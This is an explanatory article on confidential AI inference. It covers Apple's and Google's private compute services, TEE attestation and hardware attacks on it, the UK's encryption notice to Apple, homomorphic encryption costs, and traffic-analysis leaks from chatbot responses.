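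Messaging apps can use end-to-end encryption to keep providers from reading messages because their servers only pass the messages along, whereas a model has to compute on the text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the privacy risks this creates in an ordinary AI service. Outsiders cannot verify a provider's promise not to log prompts. A machine that distributes requests among servers may record thousands of users' requests while engineers look for a fault. During an outage, administrators use powerful access that is very hard to limit while they are using it, so criminals try to steal their logins.

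### How confidential inference works

The protected area in which a program runs is called a trusted execution environment. In a data centre it is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. If the hospital used a model on such a system, its letter would take this path:

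1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the host's own software never holds.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that comes from a secret inside the chip. This signed report is called an attestation. The GPU produces one too.
3. The hospital's software checks the signatures against the chipmakers' certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
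4. It encrypts the letter with a key that only the verified machine can undo. The network equipment in between carries the letter but cannot read it.
5. The processor decrypts the letter in protected memory and passes it to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU calculates on plaintext, but inside memory that the host cannot open.
6. The machine encrypts the summary for the hospital and deletes the letter.

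The hardware does not guarantee the deletion. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the program writes every prompt to a log outside the protected area, attestation will still correctly confirm that this program is running. Someone the hospital trusts therefore has to inspect the program first.

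The protection slows inference only slightly. In 2024, Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, tested Nvidia's H100 GPUs and found that the protection slowed most typical requests by less than 7%.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple set itself five requirements for PCC and published how it meets them.

| Requirement | What it demands | How Apple enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | PCC uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards | The software deletes the data after replying, and each restart makes anything left on the disk unreadable |
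| Enforceable guarantees | Technology, not promises, protects the data | The user's device encrypts the request for particular verified servers |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff cannot open a running server, even in an emergency | The servers have no remote login, no debugging tools and no general logging |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one user's data without a broad attack on the system | An outside company's relay hides the user's IP address, and only a few servers can decrypt any one request |
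| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check that the live software matches what Apple promises | Apple publishes every production version, and devices refuse servers whose software is not in a public log |

Apple also tries to keep tampered servers out of Private Cloud Compute. It photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacture, seals the server with a tamper switch and checks it again in the data centre while an outside observer watches. A device will not send data to a server that lacks the certificate Apple issues after these checks. Ernst & Young's *Independent Service Auditor’s Assurance Report* (2026) covers Apple's controls over this process from May 2025 to April 2026. An audit of procedures is useful evidence that an operator is careful, but it can't show that the software has no flaws.

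Suppose a doctor in Munich asks her iPhone to summarise the drug courier's letter, the phone uses PCC, and American prosecutors later serve a warrant on Apple. If the system works as described, Apple has no copy or log of the prompt. The relay company saw the phone's IP address but could not read the request. Prosecutors would have a better chance of finding the letter on the phone or in its backup.

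None of the five requirements concerns location, and they're meant to protect a request equally well in any country. PCC is not a model host for the hospital's own records system, because Apple built it for the AI features of Apple devices.

In June 2026 Apple began running some PCC requests in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still approves all the software, and devices trust only software it has approved. Components that could leak user data need attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, and a public ledger lists every Google machine in the system. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

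Under this arrangement, Google has the machines but cannot change the software on its own, while Apple controls the software but not the building. An authority might need help from both companies to read prompts there. Since both are American, dividing control this way offers less protection from American authorities than from a rogue employee.

### Google's rival and a service for businesses

Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes two early uses on Pixel phones, suggestions in the Magic Cue feature and summaries of voice recordings. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and Google says administrators cannot access the programs that handle user data.

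The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the design, including the TPU platform but not the part that runs on AMD processors. The exclusion matters because several of the published attacks concern AMD's technology. NCC also found that timing differences in the relay that hides users' addresses could, under certain conditions, reveal who sent a request. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google rated this risk as low because many people use the system at once.

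A business can rent the underlying hardware. Google announced confidential servers with Nvidia H100 GPUs in May 2025, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. They are for its Kubernetes service, which runs customers' software on groups of machines. The Munich hospital could load an open model there, check the attestation and send its letters only to machines that pass. Google's administrators could not simply copy a letter from memory, as they could with an ordinary rented GPU.

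This offer requires more work than a ready-made model service, because the hospital has to decide which fingerprints to accept and review them after each update. If it uses the cloud company's own tool to check the fingerprints, it's again relying on the company it wanted to guard against.

### Attacks on the hardware

Some of the most serious attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. In autumn 2025 researchers presented Battering RAM, an attack that used a $50 board to read protected data on Intel machines and plant backdoors in protected AMD ones. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a rogue cloud company or an insider with limited physical access could carry out the attack. It worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

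*TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers built a device for about $1,000 that recorded memory traffic, and used it to extract the keys that sign Intel and AMD attestations. With those keys they could run GPU work without any protection and still pass Nvidia's check. A customer would have seen a valid attestation and sent its prompts to an unprotected machine.

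*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a board with $159 of parts that discards selected writes to a server's memory. The processor in these systems can check that a value in memory is properly encrypted, but not that it's the latest one, so it goes on using old contents that the attacker prepared.

On Intel machines, the researchers used this to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory in plaintext. They also gave their own virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation. Intel offers a stronger memory mode that prevents the first attack but not the second. The attacker has to control the server's software and visit the machine once, but can do everything else remotely.

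The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first active attack of this kind on DDR5. The researchers have published the board's design.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) showed that a cloud host could use software alone to read and change protected memory on AMD machines, or to forge attestations. *SKYFALL* recovered data from protected AMD machines through traces left in the processor's cache. In April 2026, researchers from San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google reported that a malicious host could infer secrets from protected Intel machines by watching how programs use shared parts of the processor.

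AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no countermeasures to TEE.fail, because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same view. Both makers are open about this limit, but it fits badly with the sales argument that customers needn't trust their cloud company. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM's discoverers say that no software or firmware update can fix it, and Intel advises customers to protect their machines physically. AMD has made an exception at least once. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a flaw that requires physical access to exploit.

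The chipmakers treat software attacks as at least partly their responsibility. AMD gave SKYFALL an official vulnerability number, which normally comes with a fix. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to the April research by saying that programs can prevent the leak if they follow its guidance, which leaves the work to the developers of the model software.

### Why the building matters again

*AMD SEV-SNP* points out that the cloud company usually owns the building as well as running the software, so the customer must trust it not to tamper with the chips while distrusting it in everything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the setting in which a machine runs needs to be assessed separately from attestation.

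Because the attack requires physical access, the server's location matters to the hospital again. De Meulemeester and colleagues include access compelled by police or governments among the ways an attacker might reach a server. German officers could enter a data centre in Frankfurt. American authorities could not lawfully do so on their own, but they might order an American operator to fit the board for them. Whether any American law allows such an order is unsettled. Fitting the board requires switching the server off, which clears its memory, so the attack would expose only later prompts.

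Attestation doesn't tell the hospital which building the server is in. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could pass on a genuine server's attestation while the customer's encrypted connection ended at a compromised server. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of the German firm Edgeless Systems. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) traces the problem to a protocol that checks a server's software but not its location.

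The countermeasure is to identify the machine as well as its software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation responsible for a server vouch for it, so that stealing a chipmaker's key would no longer be enough. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to show which data centre a protected machine runs in. Apple's certificates and its ledger of Google's machines serve a similar purpose. All of these measures again require the customer to trust an organisation that a court can give orders to.

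A German host with confidential hardware in its own building therefore protects the letter better than an American one with the same hardware. Its staff could not casually read prompts, and no American company would control access to the building. The chips would still come from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, all American. There seems to be no public case of a government ordering a chipmaker to sign false attestations, but the customer cannot rule one out.

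Despite these attacks, confidential servers make prompts harder to steal. One administrator of an ordinary server can copy thousands of prompts remotely, but on a confidential server with current updates, someone has to physically reach the right machine and prepare it in advance. Apple makes this harder still, because an attacker who has prepared one server cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it. The technology protects best against careless or curious employees and stolen logins, and least against a state that has the operator's cooperation.

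### The British order to Apple

A state might not need physical access to the data center if it could order the provider to ship software that copies prompts. Britain has come closest in public to testing this, in a dispute about backups rather than AI.

Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the British government give a communications company a "technical capability notice", which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. A notice can require a company to remove encryption it applied itself, and can bind companies abroad. A judicial commissioner must approve each notice.

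The notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, an option for iCloud, Apple's online storage. The option keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot open their backups even under a warrant. In February 2025 Apple withdrew it in Britain. The dispute has since gone through several rounds:

- In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance, refused to keep the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret.
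- In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.
- The Financial Times reported a new order in September 2025. The later demand covered only British users, according to Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*.
- Apple's first case ended because circumstances had changed. It brought a second in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have a separate case.

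On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) rejected the government's argument that confirming a notice would damage national security. Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal stated the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and its content remains unpublished. The full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reported that users outside Britain could still switch on the encrypted option as of 21 November.

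The government says a judge can authorise the search of a home or a parcel and that online data should be no different. It adds that the notice only requires Apple to keep helping as it has for years. The comparison with physical searches works for one suspect's backup, but less well for a design change that removes protection from everyone who used the feature.

American authorities tried a related approach in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. No higher court ruled on whether such an order was valid.

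PCC's design would make a similar order harder to carry out in secret. Phones send requests only to servers whose software fingerprint is in the public log, so Apple would have to log the fingerprint of any altered version. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a fingerprint, so an altered version could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it. Apple also writes the iPhone software that checks the log, and a state could demand an update that skips the check. Researchers would have a fair chance of noticing such an update, since Apple would have to send it to phones they can inspect.

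The company is more likely to withdraw the protected service in that country, as Apple did in Britain without having to move any servers. The later demand reportedly applied to users in Britain, and where Apple stores their backups made no visible difference. A hospital choosing confidential inference should therefore also ask whether its provider would tell it if the protection ended.

### Whether regulators accept the hardware

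European data protection regulators do not seem to have approved confidential computing as a sufficient safeguard for transferring data to a country with excessive surveillance. The EDPB's Recommendations 01/2020 do not include it among the accepted measures, and they found no effective measure for cases where a cloud host needs unencrypted data.

The EDPB expects technical protection to withstand the foreign state's own resources, and researchers have forged an Intel attestation with $159 of parts. A provider could still argue that its case is different because the machine needs plaintext but the company never sees it. A regulator who knows about the forgery would probably not accept that argument for a server in Virginia whose operator the American government can compel.

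The hardware is more likely to help with the GDPR's duty of security. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, includes trusted execution environments in its guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies. For a model in Frankfurt, where the hospital makes no transfer, confidential computing would be a good way for the hospital to show how it prevents unauthorised reading. It also supports the claim that an American-owned processor is reliable, though the operator's physical custody of the machines weakens that claim.

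A foreign-owned provider might also offer such hardware as proof under the proposed EU cloud law, but given DDRop, an auditor would have to check who can open the server cabinets.

### The price of never decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the host, the building or the chipmaker. It lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can decrypt. The hospital would keep the key in Munich, and a server in any country would handle only encrypted data. This would come much closer to what the EDPB accepts.

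The obstacle is the amount of computation the method requires. It offers only a few basic operations, mainly addition, multiplication and shifting the positions of numbers, so programmers have to approximate the other functions in a language model. Each multiplication also adds noise to the encrypted data, and the computer must regularly run a computationally intensive step to clear it.

*MOAI* (2026) measured how long encrypted inference takes with BERT, a small language model that analyses text but does not write it. An input of up to 128 tokens took 2.36 minutes on a GPU and 9.6 minutes on an ordinary processor. Without encryption, a GPU needs milliseconds. These times are averages over a batch of 256 inputs, so a single hospital letter would have to wait about ten hours for the whole batch to finish on the GPU. A typical letter is also many times longer than 128 tokens, and a model that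 writes summaries is much larger than BERT.

Progress is quick, though. *Cachemir* (2026) adapted the method to models that generate text, including Llama-3-8B, and ran its tests on a single-GPU server. In September, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presented open code for the same model, and in November *TurboFHE* (2026) presented a system that spreads the work over several GPUs. Llama-3-8B is still a small model from 2024, with 8 billion parameters. The method might suit a brief classification task that can run overnight, but it is too slow for a doctor waiting for a summary.

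Other researchers split a prompt into random-looking shares and give them to separate parties, which compute the answer together. No party can read the prompt from its own share. The parties have to exchange large amounts of data, and the protection fails if they pool their shares or if one government can compel them all to do so.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Even when the host cannot read a prompt, anyone on the network path, such as an internet company, the hospital's Wi-Fi operator or an agency that taps a cable, can record the size and timing of the packets that carry the answer. Encryption hides the words but not these patterns. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and longer words make larger packets.

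*Whisper Leak* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise from such patterns whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. It tested 28 models, with money laundering as the topic. For many of the models, the classifier could identify 5 to 20% of the relevant conversations without a false alarm, even when only one conversation in 10,000 was relevant. An agency could use this to find people to investigate further, although it would miss most of them. *NetEcho* (2025) tried to reconstruct whole conversations, and examined seven common ways of setting up a chatbot service.

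After the Whisper Leak researchers warned them, OpenAI, Microsoft and others began adding random text to disguise packet sizes. Some services remained vulnerable. In September 2026, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* found that models could still be told apart by their traffic patterns, and that the type of prompt affected the timing of the reply.

Confidential computing does not help here, because the observer is outside the protected machine. Location helps a little, because traffic normally crosses fewer foreign cables if the hospital and the server are both in Germany. A simpler remedy is for the hospital's software to ask for the whole discharge summary at once, since it doesn't have to appear word by word. An observer would then see one encrypted block and could learn little more than its length and how long the model took.
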